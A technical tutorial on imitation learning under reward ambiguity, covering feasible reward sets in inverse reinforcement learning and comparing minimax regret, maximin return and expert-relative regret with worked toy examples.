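# Imitation learning by minimising worst-case regret when the reward is uncertain

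## Why demonstrations do not settle the reward

In imitation learning, an agent learns a task from demonstrations, such as recorded drives, so the designer does not have to write down a numerical objective. This suits tasks that are easier to show than to describe, which includes most everyday tasks. For example, a person can drive well without being able to say how many extra minutes a smoother ride is worth.

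Demonstrations show what the expert did but not the objective behind it. Usually many objectives fit the same behaviour but favour different actions in situations the demonstrations do not cover. One response is imitation learning by minimax regret, which keeps every objective that fits. For each objective, a behaviour's regret is how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour, and the method chooses the behaviour whose largest regret is smallest. A formal statement requires the standard model of sequential decisions and a description of the objectives that fit the demonstrations.

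### The decision problem

A Markov decision process models an agent that acts step by step. It consists of states $s$, actions $a$, transition probabilities $p(s'\mid s,a)$ for landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a starting state, a reward $r(s,a)$ for each state-action pair, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its return is the expected discounted sum of the rewards it collects:

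$$J(\pi,r)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

Most of what follows uses one small example. There are two rooms, a hall and a kitchen, each with a green and a red button. From either room, pressing green puts the agent in the kitchen at the next step, and pressing red puts it in the hall. Let $\gamma=1/2$. The expert starts in the hall and always presses green.

The occupancy measure $d_\pi(s,a)=\sum_t\gamma^t\Pr_\pi(s_t=s,a_t=a)$ records how often, with discounting, a policy visits each state-action pair. Swapping the order of the two sums in the return gives

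$$J(\pi,r)=\sum_{s,a}d_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a),$$

so the return is the inner product of occupancy and reward. The expert in the two rooms presses green in the hall once, at step 0, and in the kitchen at every later step, which gives occupancies of 1 and $\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\dots=1$. If each step in the kitchen pays 1 and the hall pays nothing, the return is 1. (Many papers multiply the occupancy by $1-\gamma$ so that its entries sum to one; the inner product then needs dividing by $1-\gamma$.)

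The identity is useful because the policy and the environment, which are known, enter only through $d_\pi$, while the expert's objective, which is unknown, enters only through $r$. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, write the possible occupancies as the non-negative vectors that satisfy one linear balance equation per state, in which the flow leaving a state equals the flow that started there plus the discounted flow that arrives. Finding the best policy for a known reward is then a linear program.

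### Copying the actions or inferring the reward

Behaviour cloning fits a policy by supervised learning, with each recorded state as the input and the expert's action there as the correct output, without inferring a reward. In the two rooms, it learns to press green. If an electrician later swaps the wires so that green leads to the hall, the cloned policy still presses green, and the data don't determine whether that is right.

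Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the reward and then plans with it. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces this problem to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether optimal controls reveal the coefficients of a quadratic cost, and to economists who inferred utility functions from choices in the 1970s. Researchers usually want the reward because it describes the task separately from the environment. *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards* (Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues, 2021) contrasts the reward with a cloned policy, which is tied to the environment of the demonstrations.

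Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised the rewards under which a given policy is optimal and found a large set of them, a problem they called degeneracy. As a heuristic, they chose a reward from this set that separates the observed policy as far as possible from other policies, which a linear program can do. This produces a single answer, but the preference for wide separation comes from the algorithm, not the expert. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, then showed that a learner can come close to the expert's performance, measured by the expert's own unknown reward, without recovering that reward. Whether degeneracy does harm therefore depends on which rewards are left and what the agent has to do next.

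### Changes to a reward that leave the behaviour alone

Any constant reward, including zero, fits any demonstration because every policy is optimal under it. Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change which policies are optimal, so behaviour alone cannot determine the reward's scale.

Potential shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state. In the discounted return, the $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ from the first step cancels the $-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ from the second, and so on, until only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. Every policy's return from a given start state therefore shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment.

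Shaping can make a reward look like a different goal. Suppose the original reward is 1 for each step in the kitchen and 0 for each step in the hall, with $\Phi=1$ in the kitchen and $\Phi=0$ in the hall. After shaping, the reward for pressing green is $0+\tfrac12-0=\tfrac12$ in the hall and $1+\tfrac12-1=\tfrac12$ in the kitchen. The reward for pressing red is 0 in both rooms. Doubling these values gives a reward of 1 for pressing the green button. An expert's choices in these two rooms therefore cannot show whether it wants to be in the kitchen or to press the green button.

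States that the expert never enters leave the reward even less determined. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that the reward in those states is effectively unconstrained, except that the rewards for steps leading out of the visited states may have to compensate. Suppose the expert starts in the kitchen, gets a reward of 1 for each green press and never sees the hall. The hall could give a reward of 100 per step, which makes it worth 200, as long as the reward for pressing red in the kitchen is −98 or lower. At −98, leaving is worth $-98+\tfrac12\cdot 200=2$, the same as the expert's policy. The expert can therefore stay in the kitchen even though being in the hall is worth far more. Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022), in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a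 similar example, in which a person prefers a treasure to a carrot but recommends another path because the treasure is too hard to reach.

### The full set for an optimal expert

For an expert whose policy is optimal and fully known, there is a formula for every reward that fits. Let $V(s)$ be the expert's value in state $s$, meaning the return from $s$ onwards, and let $Q(s,a)$ be the return from taking action $a$ once and following the expert after that. The difference $Q(s,a)-V(s)$ is the advantage of the action. The expert's policy is optimal exactly when the advantage is zero for the actions the expert takes and zero or negative for all the others, a condition that goes back to Ng and Russell. Metelli and colleagues turn it into an explicit form. A reward is feasible if and only if some function $V$ and some $\zeta\ge 0$ satisfy

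$$r(s,a)=V(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')-\zeta(s,a),$$

with $\zeta(s,a)=0$ for every action that the expert takes with positive probability.

By definition, $Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)V(s')$. If the expert is optimal, then $Q(s,a)=V(s)-\zeta(s,a)$, where $\zeta$ is the shortfall of an action, and rearranging gives $r(s,a)=V(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)V(s')-\zeta(s,a)$. Conversely, this formula defines a reward for any $V$ and any $\zeta$ that is zero on the expert's actions and nonnegative elsewhere. On the expert's actions, the formula is the Bellman equation of the expert's policy, which has only one solution, so $V$ is the expert's value. No other action has a positive advantage, so the policy is optimal. The first two terms of the formula are potential shaping of the zero reward, with $\Phi=-V$. The third is a penalty of any size on actions the expert did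 not take.

In the two rooms the formula becomes $r(\text{hall, green})=V_h-\tfrac12V_k$ and $r(\text{kitchen, green})=\tfrac12V_k$ for the expert's actions, and $r(\text{hall, red})=\tfrac12V_h-\zeta_h$ and $r(\text{kitchen, red})=V_k-\tfrac12V_h-\zeta_k$ for the others. Different choices of the four free numbers give rewards with quite different readings:

| Reading of the reward | $V_h$ | $V_k$ | $\zeta_h$ | $\zeta_k$ | Hall, green | Kitchen, green | Hall, red | Kitchen, red |
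|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be in the kitchen | 1 | 2 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Press green | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Everything pays 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Nothing pays | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The formula also excludes rewards that the demonstrations contradict. For example, someone with a reward of 1 for each step in the hall and 0 in the kitchen would have pressed red, but the expert did not. This reward would give the expert $V_h=1$ and $V_k=0$, so $r(\text{hall, red})=1$ would require $\zeta_h=-\tfrac12$, which is not allowed.

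When each state has a unique best action, rewarding that action and giving every other action zero keeps the best actions optimal if the reward is the same in every state, but not in general. Cao and colleagues remark that any positive rewards would do. But if green earns 10 in the hall and 1 in the kitchen, and red earns nothing, it becomes worth choosing red in the kitchen to go back to the hall and collect the 10 again.

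Whether the set includes the zero reward depends on how one treats ties. The formula lets $\zeta$ be zero for an action that the expert avoids, so the expert may have been indifferent. Skalse and colleagues consider an expert who takes every optimal action with positive probability. Each untaken action must then be strictly worse, which rules out constant rewards, and the remaining rewards all have the same optimal policies in that environment. This is a strong assumption about a human demonstrator, who may well choose among equally good options by habit.

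Even so, the set is large. A reward in the two rooms is four numbers, and the formula has four free parameters, of which two only have to be non-negative. An optimal expert therefore narrows the space of rewards to a wedge without reducing its dimension. Oddly, an expert who makes mistakes in a known pattern reveals more. Cao and colleagues study an expert who maximises reward plus a bonus, with weight $\lambda$, for keeping the choice of action random. Such an expert takes every action sometimes, and worse actions less often. The rewards that fit are

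$$r(s,a)=V(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')+\lambda\log\pi_E(a\mid s),$$

where $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy and $V$ now counts the bonus. The free penalty $\zeta$ has gone: with $\lambda$ known, the frequency of each mistake measures how bad it is. What survives is $V$, one free number per state. If the expert in the two rooms presses green nine times in ten and $\lambda=1$, red must be worse by $\log 9\approx 2.2$. A reward of 2.2 for each green press fits that exactly, and so does a reward of 4.4 for each step in the kitchen.

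### What more data can and cannot remove

All the sets above assume that the expert's policy and the transition probabilities are known exactly, so they describe the ambiguity that remains even with unlimited data. In the two rooms, if the expert is known to be deterministic, one press in each room reveals the whole policy, and further recordings do not reduce the ambiguity.

Having few demonstrations adds a separate uncertainty, about where the boundary of the feasible set lies. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measure how many samples it takes to locate it. Their learner may query any state and action for a next state and an expert action. They call an estimated set accurate to within $\epsilon$ if every reward in either set has a counterpart in the other that differs by at most $\epsilon$ in every entry. With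 $S$ states, $A$ actions, a task of $H$ steps and a failure probability $\delta$, any algorithm needs on the order of

$$\frac{H^3SA}{\epsilon^2}\Big(\log\frac1\delta+S\Big)$$

samples in the worst case, and sampling uniformly achieves this up to logarithmic factors. Halving the error thus takes four times the data. But the estimate converges to the feasible set, however large that is, and never to a single reward inside it.

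Extra assumptions about the reward shrink the feasible set but can make it harder to estimate. In the same paper, the set changes smoothly with the estimated transition probabilities if rewards may depend on state, action and time. If rewards may depend only on state and time, an arbitrarily small error in the transitions can move the set by at least 1, on a scale from −1 to 1. Estimation is harder still when the learner has only a fixed batch of recordings and cannot make queries. For that setting, *Reward Compatibility* (2025) recounts a result by Lazzati and colleagues in which the learner estimates a subset and a superset of the feasible set, the tightest that can be learned from such data.

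Watching the expert under different conditions can reduce the ambiguity that remains. Cao and colleagues prove that observing the same noisy expert under two sufficiently different sets of transition probabilities, or under two discount factors in suitable cases, determines the reward up to a constant. Swapping the wires in the two rooms is a large enough change, because an expert who likes green buttons keeps pressing green, while one who likes kitchens switches to red. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on this idea by letting the learner choose the dynamics in which to watch the expert. Often, though, no second environment is available, and the agent has to act on the data it has.

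### Regret and the worst-case choice

After the swap, the two experts' rewards call for opposite behaviour, even though they agreed on every demonstration. If the reward is for being in the kitchen, the agent should press red. If it is for pressing green, the agent should press green and stay in the hall for ever. Smaller changes can cause the same kind of problem. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that there is no general guarantee against it even when only the discount factor changes.

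Regret measures what a wrong guess costs. Under a given reward it is the return of the best policy minus the return of the chosen one:

$$\mathrm{Regret}(\pi,r)=\max_{\pi'}J(\pi',r)-J(\pi,r).$$

A policy's regret under a given reward is never negative, and it is zero when the policy is optimal for that reward. Minimax regret means choosing the policy whose largest regret, across all the rewards still considered possible, is smallest. The rule comes from decision theory. Abraham Wald had proposed choosing the act whose worst loss is least, and in 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage proposed a version that measures loss relative to the best act available in each state of the world. Here the unknown state of the world is the reward.

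In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) defend a worst-case choice by arguing that the demonstrations establish only that the true reward lies in the feasible set. The demonstrations don't provide probabilities for the rewards in that set, so averaging over them requires adding a prior. The smallest achievable worst-case loss also measures how little the demonstrations reveal about the task at hand. If this loss is too large, one can collect more feedback or accept a weaker guarantee.

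Suppose the wires are swapped, the agent starts in the hall, and only the kitchen reward and the green-button reward are in play. Always pressing red has regret 0 under the kitchen reward and 2 under the green-button reward. Always pressing green has regret 1 under the kitchen reward and 0 under the green-button reward. Pressing red with probability one third at each step minimises the worst-case regret, giving 2/3 under either reward. That policy is optimal for neither reward, and neither expert would have chosen it.

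When the expert is optimal and fully observed, minimising worst-case regret can improve on copying the expert only if something about the task has changed. In the original task, the expert's policy has zero regret under every feasible reward by definition, so copying it already minimises worst-case regret. If the demonstrator is not quite optimal, the set of feasible rewards must be wider. Kim and colleagues, for example, include every reward under which the demonstrator falls short of optimal by no more than a stated amount.

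The 2/3 also depends on giving a green press and a step in the kitchen the same reward of 1, a choice that no demonstration supports. If a green press had a reward of 10, the compromise would be to press red about once in 21 steps. And if the set contained every multiple of every feasible reward, the worst-case regret would be infinite for any policy that was not optimal under even one of them. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) point out in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* that a worst-case method therefore has to bound the feasible set first, and that it is not clear what bias a particular bound introduces.

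## Three worst-case objectives, and when they differ from copying the expert

Suppose the designer has a bounded set $\mathcal R$ of plausible rewards and must choose one policy without knowing which reward is true. A worst-case method evaluates each policy under the reward in $\mathcal R$ least favourable to it. That can be the reward under which the policy's return falls furthest below the expert's, the one under which it falls furthest below the best possible return, or the one under which it is lowest. These three definitions give different objectives, which can lead to opposite behaviour from the same demonstrations.

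### What each objective guarantees

Let $\pi_E$ be the expert's policy and $J^*(r)=\max_{\pi'}J(\pi',r)$ the best achievable return under the reward $r$. Minimising worst-case expert-relative regret means solving

$$\min_\pi\max_{r\in\mathcal R}\big[J(\pi_E,r)-J(\pi,r)\big].$$

The expert's own policy scores zero under every reward, so the solution's worst case is zero or below, which means the solution is at least as good as the expert under every reward in the set. *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020), a paper on simulating drivers, adds that this guarantee requires the true reward to be in the set. The same condition applies to all three objectives. Adversarial imitation, which trains a policy against an opponent that picks the reward, builds on expert-relative regret.

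Minimax regret replaces the expert's return with the best achievable one:

$$\min_\pi\max_{r\in\mathcal R}\big[J^*(r)-J(\pi,r)\big].$$

If the solution's worst-case regret is $\delta$, no policy can earn more than $\delta$ above it, whichever reward in the set is true. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, emphasise this bound as an advantage over maximising the average return under a prior.

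Maximin return makes no comparison at all:

$$\max_\pi\min_{r\in\mathcal R}J(\pi,r).$$

Maximising the worst-case return guarantees a minimum return. This is Wald's rule applied to payoffs. The lecture slides *Games Against Nature* (TU Delft, 2010) recommend it to people in charge of health, security or safety, and Savage's regret rule to elected officials, who may have to justify their decisions afterwards.

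All three objectives have the form

$$\min_\pi\max_{r\in\mathcal R}\big[b(r)-J(\pi,r)\big],$$

where the benchmark $b(r)$ is the expert's return, the best return or zero. They differ only in that benchmark.

### An example with two routes

*Learning safe policies with expert guidance* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2018) gives a small example to distinguish its maximin method from apprenticeship learning, which aims to do at least as well as the expert. In the example, an agent can take one of two routes, and there are two candidate rewards, $w_1$ and $w_2$.

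| | Return under $w_1$ | Return under $w_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's route | 100 | 70 |
| Other route | 90 | 90 |

The designer assumes that the expert is at most 25 below optimal. Both rewards are consistent with this assumption, since the expert's route is optimal under $w_1$ and 20 below optimal under $w_2$.

Let $p$ be the probability that the agent takes the expert's route. Its expected return is $100p+90(1-p)=90+10p$ under $w_1$ and $70p+90(1-p)=90-20p$ under $w_2$.

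Expert-relative regret is the expert's return minus the agent's, which is $100-(90+10p)=10(1-p)$ under $w_1$ and $70-(90-20p)=-20(1-p)$ under $w_2$. The larger of the two is $10(1-p)$, which is smallest at $p=1$, so the agent always takes the expert's route. The other route would earn 20 more than the expert under $w_2$ but 10 less under $w_1$, and only the worst case counts.

The best returns are 100 under $w_1$ and 90 under $w_2$, so the regrets are $10(1-p)$ and $90-(90-20p)=20p$. Minimax regret minimises the larger of the two. Raising $p$ lowers the first and raises the second, so the larger is smallest when they are equal. Solving $10(1-p)=20p$ gives $p=1/3$, with a worst regret of $20/3\approx6.67$.

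Maximin return maximises the smaller of $90+10p$ and $90-20p$, which is always $90-20p$. This is largest at $p=0$, where the agent never takes the expert's route and earns 90 for certain.

| Objective | $p$ | Return under $w_1$ | Return under $w_2$ | Regret under $w_1$ | Regret under $w_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-relative regret | 1 | 100 | 70 | 0 | 20 |
| Minimax regret | 1/3 | 93.33 | 83.33 | 6.67 | 6.67 |
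| Maximin return | 0 | 90 | 90 | 10 | 0 |

Huang and colleagues note that every weighted average of $w_1$ and $w_2$ is also consistent with the expert. Adding these averages to the set does not change any of the three objectives here. The return and the expert-relative regret are linear in the reward, and the regret is convex in it, so the worst case is always at $w_1$ or $w_2$.

The 6.67 is an average over the agent's random choice of route. If $w_2$ is the true reward, the agent loses 20 on a third of its trips and nothing on the rest. That may be acceptable for a delivery robot that makes the trip every day, but less so for a decision made only once. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) derives the same kind of randomisation for choosing between a treatment and a control when the data do not determine which is better. If the rule must not randomise, it picks the option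 with the smaller worst regret. In the two-route example, that is the route the expert did not take, which has a worst regret of 10, compared with 20 for the expert's route.

### Adding constants, rescaling and adding options

Now suppose that $w_2$ also gives a reward of 30 for reaching the destination, which both routes do. Returns under $w_2$ rise to 100 for the expert's route and 120 for the other. The maximin objective is now the smaller of $90+10p$ and $120-20p$, which is largest at $p=1$, so the maximin agent always takes the expert's route, whereas before it never did. The regret under $w_2$ is still $120-(120-20p)=20p$, so minimax regret still gives $p=1/3$. In general, adding a constant to every policy's return raises the best return and the expert's return by the same amount, so the constant cancels out of both kinds of regret.

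Demonstrations contain no information about such constants. Potential shaping, for example, can add one without changing the expert's behaviour. The maximin choice can therefore depend on a number the designer had to supply.

In the extreme case where the set contains the zero reward and no reward in the set is ever negative, every policy has a worst-case return of zero, so all policies tie under maximin return. The zero reward is harmless under minimax regret, because every policy has zero regret under it.

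Decision theorists noticed this difference early. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, compared such rules by their axioms. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, cites Milnor's postulate of column linearity, which requires that adding a constant to every payoff in one state leave the ranking of acts unchanged. Wald's maximin rule violates this postulate. Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, illustrate the consequences with two acts. The first yields 0 in a bad state and 20 in a good one, and the second yields 1 and 10. Maximin chooses the second act, giving up 10 in the good state to gain 1 in the bad state. Minimax regret chooses the first, because its worst regret is 1, compared with 10 for the second. In the same way, a reward under which every policy does badly can determine the maximin choice,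 even when the policies hardly differ under it.

Rescaling a reward, however, affects both rules. Multiplying $w_2$ by 1.25 makes the routes earn 87.5 and 112.5. The regret under $w_2$ becomes $25p$, and setting this equal to $10(1-p)$ gives $p=2/7$, with a worst-case regret of 7.14. The maximin objective becomes the smaller of $90+10p$ and $112.5-25p$, which is largest at $p=9/14$. Minimax regret uses the expert's route slightly less than before, and maximin return uses it far more.

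The factor 1.25 is the largest that the tolerance allows, since it raises the expert's shortfall under $w_2$ to exactly 25. But the tolerance does not limit the scale of $w_1$, because the expert is optimal under $w_1$ and has no shortfall at any scale. If the set also included $w_1$ multiplied by 1,000, the agent would have to take the expert's route almost every time to keep its worst regret low. So if only the tolerance limits the set, minimising worst-case regret again leads the agent to copy the expert. Puppe and Schlag note that rules based on differences within a state still need payoffs to be comparable across states. Here, a loss of 10 under $w_1$ must be as bad as a loss of 10 under $w_2$, and an expert's behaviour does not establish that.

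Unlike maximin return, minimax regret has the weakness that its choice can depend on options the agent never takes. For example, adding a third route that earns 120 under $w_1$ and 0 under $w_2$ leaves the expert 20 below optimal under both rewards, still within the tolerance. The regrets under $w_1$ and $w_2$ are then 20 and 20 for the expert's route, 30 and 0 for the other route, and 0 and 90 for the new one. No mixture keeps both regrets below 20, so minimax regret now takes the expert's route every time. The new route changes $p$ from 1/3 to 1 even though the agent never takes it, while maximin return still gives $p=0$. According to TU Delft, Savage's rule violates an axiom against this, called row adjunction.

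In a sequential task, the agent also loses options as it moves. Suppose it reaches the turning for the third route first. At the start, the minimax-regret choice is the expert's route. Once the agent has passed the turning, only two routes remain, and recalculating gives $p=1/3$ again. Halpern and Leung (2016), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, prove that such reversals do not occur if the decision maker learns nothing new along the way and still compares its choices with the options it has lost. For the agent, this means computing regret from the original start state and keeping to the resulting policy.

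Regan and Boutilier still prefer regret because they think a policy should be penalised under a reward only if another policy would have done better under that same reward. In their experiments with twenty random decision problems, minimax-regret policies lost much less under the true reward than maximin policies. Each method also chose what to ask a simulated user about the reward, and some of the advantage came from the minimax-regret method choosing better questions.

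### When copying is already optimal

The regret of any policy splits into two parts:

$$J^*(r)-J(\pi,r)=\big[J(\pi_E,r)-J(\pi,r)\big]+\big[J^*(r)-J(\pi_E,r)\big].$$

The first bracket is the policy's expert-relative regret. The second is the expert's own shortfall, which does not depend on the policy.

If the expert is optimal under every reward in $\mathcal R$, the shortfall is always zero, so minimax regret and expert-relative regret are the same objective. Copying the expert then has zero regret under every reward, which minimises the worst-case regret. Another policy can tie only if it is also optimal under every reward in the set. Copying also maximises the worst-case return, because $J(\pi_E,r)\ge J(\pi,r)$ for every policy $\pi$ and every reward $r\in\mathcal R$. So none of the three objectives improves on an exact copy in the environment of the demonstrations.

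If the expert is at most $e$ below optimal under every reward in $\mathcal R$, then copying has a worst regret of at most $e$, and so does the minimax-regret policy. Minimax regret can therefore lower the worst regret by at most $e$ compared with copying. Because the expert's return never exceeds the optimal return, the agent's expert-relative regret is no larger than its regret, so the minimax-regret policy is never more than $e$ worse than the expert. In the two-route example, copying has a worst regret of 20. The minimax-regret policy lowers this to 6.67, but its return under $w_1$ is 6.67 below the expert's.

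Lazzati and Metelli give a similar explanation of why much early inverse reinforcement learning could ignore reward ambiguity. The aim was to imitate the expert in the same environment, where the differences between feasible rewards did not matter. The ambiguity became a problem when researchers applied a recovered reward in a new environment.

### Four reasons to depart from copying

The argument for copying assumes that the expert is optimal, the learner knows the expert's whole policy, the task stays the same, and the learner can do what the expert did. Each of these assumptions can fail in practice.

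Minimax regret can sometimes improve on an expert who makes mistakes, but not always. A policy can have a lower worst-case regret than the expert only if it beats the expert under every reward where the expert's shortfall is largest. With two routes, the shortfall is largest under $w_2$ alone, and the other route is better under that reward. With the third route added, the shortfall is 20 under both rewards, and no mixture of routes beats the expert under both. Copying the expert is then again the best choice, even though the expert is suboptimal under each reward.

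Incomplete data can make it impossible to copy the expert exactly. If the learner's copy earns up to $\delta$ less than the expert under some reward in the set, its worst regret can reach $e+\delta$, and the recordings do not keep $\delta$ small in states that the expert never entered. Recall the two rooms in which green leads to the kitchen and red to the hall. Suppose every recording starts in the kitchen and the expert always presses green, so the hall never appears. An agent that starts in the hall has no action to copy. But if $\mathcal R$ contains only the rewards for being in the kitchen and for pressing green, pressing green in the hall has zero regret under both, so a learner that minimises worst-case regret would press green there.

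If the environment changes, the objectives can differ from copying the expert even when the expert was perfect. Suppose the expert's road earns 100 under each of two candidate rewards, while road B earns 90 and 60 and road C earns 60 and 90. The expert is optimal under both rewards, but then its road closes. The expert never had to choose between B and C, so there is no choice to copy. Always taking the same road has a worst-case regret of 30, and tossing a fair coin between them reduces it to 15. These figures compare each policy with the best road still open, which is how Lazzati and Metelli define the loss for planning under new dynamics or new constraints. For imitation, they use the absolute difference between the agent's return and the expert's, so doing better than the expert also counts as an error.

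After such a change, the designer must also recompute the regret. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026), a paper on learning what stakeholders value, warns that a regret bound for one set of feasible policies generally does not carry over to another. Its method therefore tries to recover the stakeholders' values themselves, so they can still be used when the feasible policies change.

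Finally, the learner may be unable to act as the expert does, for example because its sensors miss something the expert can see. Behaviour cloning then tends to select the policy that agrees with the expert's actions most often, but the remaining disagreements may greatly reduce the return. Suppose the expert's return is 100, the best possible, under both candidate rewards. A close imitation gets 98 under one reward and 40 under the other, while a cautious policy that resembles the expert less gets 85 under both. Their worst-case regrets are 60 and 15, so the cautious policy minimises worst-case regret.

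That answer depends on comparing the learner with the best policy of all. If we instead compare it with the best policy available to it, as *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* does, the benchmarks become 98 and 85. The close imitation has regrets of 0 and 45, and the cautious policy has regrets of 13 and 0. The minimax choice is to use the close imitation about 22% of the time. Which comparison is appropriate depends on whether the designer could still give the learner better sensors.

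### Huang and colleagues' maximin method

In 2018, Huang and colleagues used maximin return to train agents for environments that differed from the expert's. They assumed that the reward in a state is a weighted sum of known features, such as the type of terrain, with unknown weights $w$. A policy's return is then $w\cdot\mu$, where $\mu$ is the vector of discounted feature totals under that policy. The set of rewards contains all weights, within fixed bounds, for which the expert's return is at most $\epsilon$ below optimal. Several experts, each in a different environment, can add constraints if the environments share the same features. The set then contains only the weights that satisfy every expert's constraints.

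Writing out these constraints is impractical because there is one for every policy that might have beaten the expert, so the method checks candidate weights one at a time. For each candidate, an ordinary planner finds the best policy. If that policy beats the expert by more than $\epsilon$, the weights are inconsistent with the demonstration, and the comparison gives a linear inequality that excludes them. The ellipsoid method, a general optimisation technique, uses these checks to find the exact maximin policy in polynomial time, provided that the planner is exact and also runs in polynomial time. The solution is usually a random mixture of policies that the planner found.

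Because the ellipsoid method is slow in practice, Huang and colleagues also proposed an algorithm based on follow-the-perturbed-leader. It treats the problem as a repeated game. In each round, the agent plans for the sum of the weights the adversary has chosen so far, plus random noise. The adversary picks the consistent weights that are worst for the sum of the agent's past feature totals, again with noise. After $T$ rounds, the agent mixes all its policies equally. With $k$ features, the mixture's worst-case return is, with high probability, within an amount of order $k^2/\sqrt T$ of the best possible, so halving this error bound takes four times as many rounds.

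These algorithms depend on the return being linear in the reward, which makes the worst reward for a given policy easy to find. But regret contains the term $J^*(r)$, which is convex in the reward, and maximising a convex function over a large set is hard in general. As *Flexible Near Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty* (2026) recounts, Xu and Mannor proved in 2009 that minimising worst-case regret under uncertain rewards is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding the best single deterministic policy is NP-hard even for a finite list of environments that may differ in both rewards and transitions.

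In Huang and colleagues' main experiment, the expert crossed a 10×10 grid to reach a goal with a reward of 10. The grid had four types of terrain, each with a penalty between 0 and 0.5 per step. The agent then had to cross a 50×50 grid that also contained a fifth type. Over 100 runs, the maximin agent never entered the unfamiliar terrain, and it used the other four types in proportions close to the expert's. A baseline agent, which knew the true penalties for the four familiar types and guessed the fifth at random, often crossed the unfamiliar terrain. When 10% of moves went in a random direction, the maximin agent stayed farther from the unfamiliar terrain but sometimes ended up on it.

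The demonstration contained no information about the fifth terrain, so it did not constrain that terrain's reward weight. The adversary could therefore set the weight as low as the bounds allowed. The agent avoided the terrain because of the objective and the bounds, and it would have avoided a harmless shortcut just as thoroughly.

Minimax regret takes the possible benefit into account, which isn't always an advantage. Suppose a familiar path earns 90 and a path over unknown ground could earn anything from 50 to 120. The maximin agent takes the familiar path. If the minimax-regret agent takes the unknown path with probability $q$, its regret is $30(1-q)$ when that path earns 120 and $40q$ when it earns 50. The larger of these is smallest when they are equal, at $q=3/7$, so the agent takes the unknown path on about 43% of trips. If a return of 50 means a wrecked robot, a designer may well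 prefer the maximin policy.

A second experiment tested the effect of adding another expert. The task was to balance a pole on a moving cart, with a blue zone to the left of the centre and a yellow zone to the right. Expert A had learned in a world with only the blue zone, which gave a penalty of 2 per step. Expert B had learned in a world with only the yellow zone, which gave a reward of 2 per step. With only A's policy to learn from, the maximin agent stayed in a narrow band slightly right of centre and avoided both zones. With both policies, it moved further right, into the yellow zone, because B's behaviour had ruled out rewards that penalised yellow. Huang and colleagues reported where the cart spent its time but not the agent's returns, so the experiment shows that the second expert changed the agent's behaviour but not how much this affected its returns.

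## Choosing the set of plausible rewards

Huang and colleagues' agent avoided the unfamiliar terrain because its set of rewards allowed a large penalty there. A worst-case method guards against every reward in the set $\mathcal R$, however unlikely, and ignores all others, so the designer's main decision is which rewards to include. Demonstrations help with this decision only when combined with an assumption about how the demonstrator chooses actions.

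### Sets built from one demonstrator

The table lists common assumptions about an expert with policy $\pi_E$ and the rewards that remain plausible under each one. As before, $J^*(r)$ is the best achievable return under $r$. $Q^*(s,a)$ is the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards.

| Assumption about the expert | Rewards in the set |
|---|---|
| None, but the reward is linear in known features $\phi$ | $r=w\cdot\phi$ with $\lVert w\rVert_2\le 1$ |
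| Optimal | $J(\pi_E,r)=J^*(r)$ |
| At most $e$ below optimal | $J(\pi_E,r)\ge J^*(r)-e$ |
| Earns at least a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the optimum | $J(\pi_E,r)\ge(1-\varepsilon)J^*(r)$ |
| Noisily rational (Boltzmann) | $\pi_E(a\mid s)\propto e^{Q^*(s,a)/\beta}$ |

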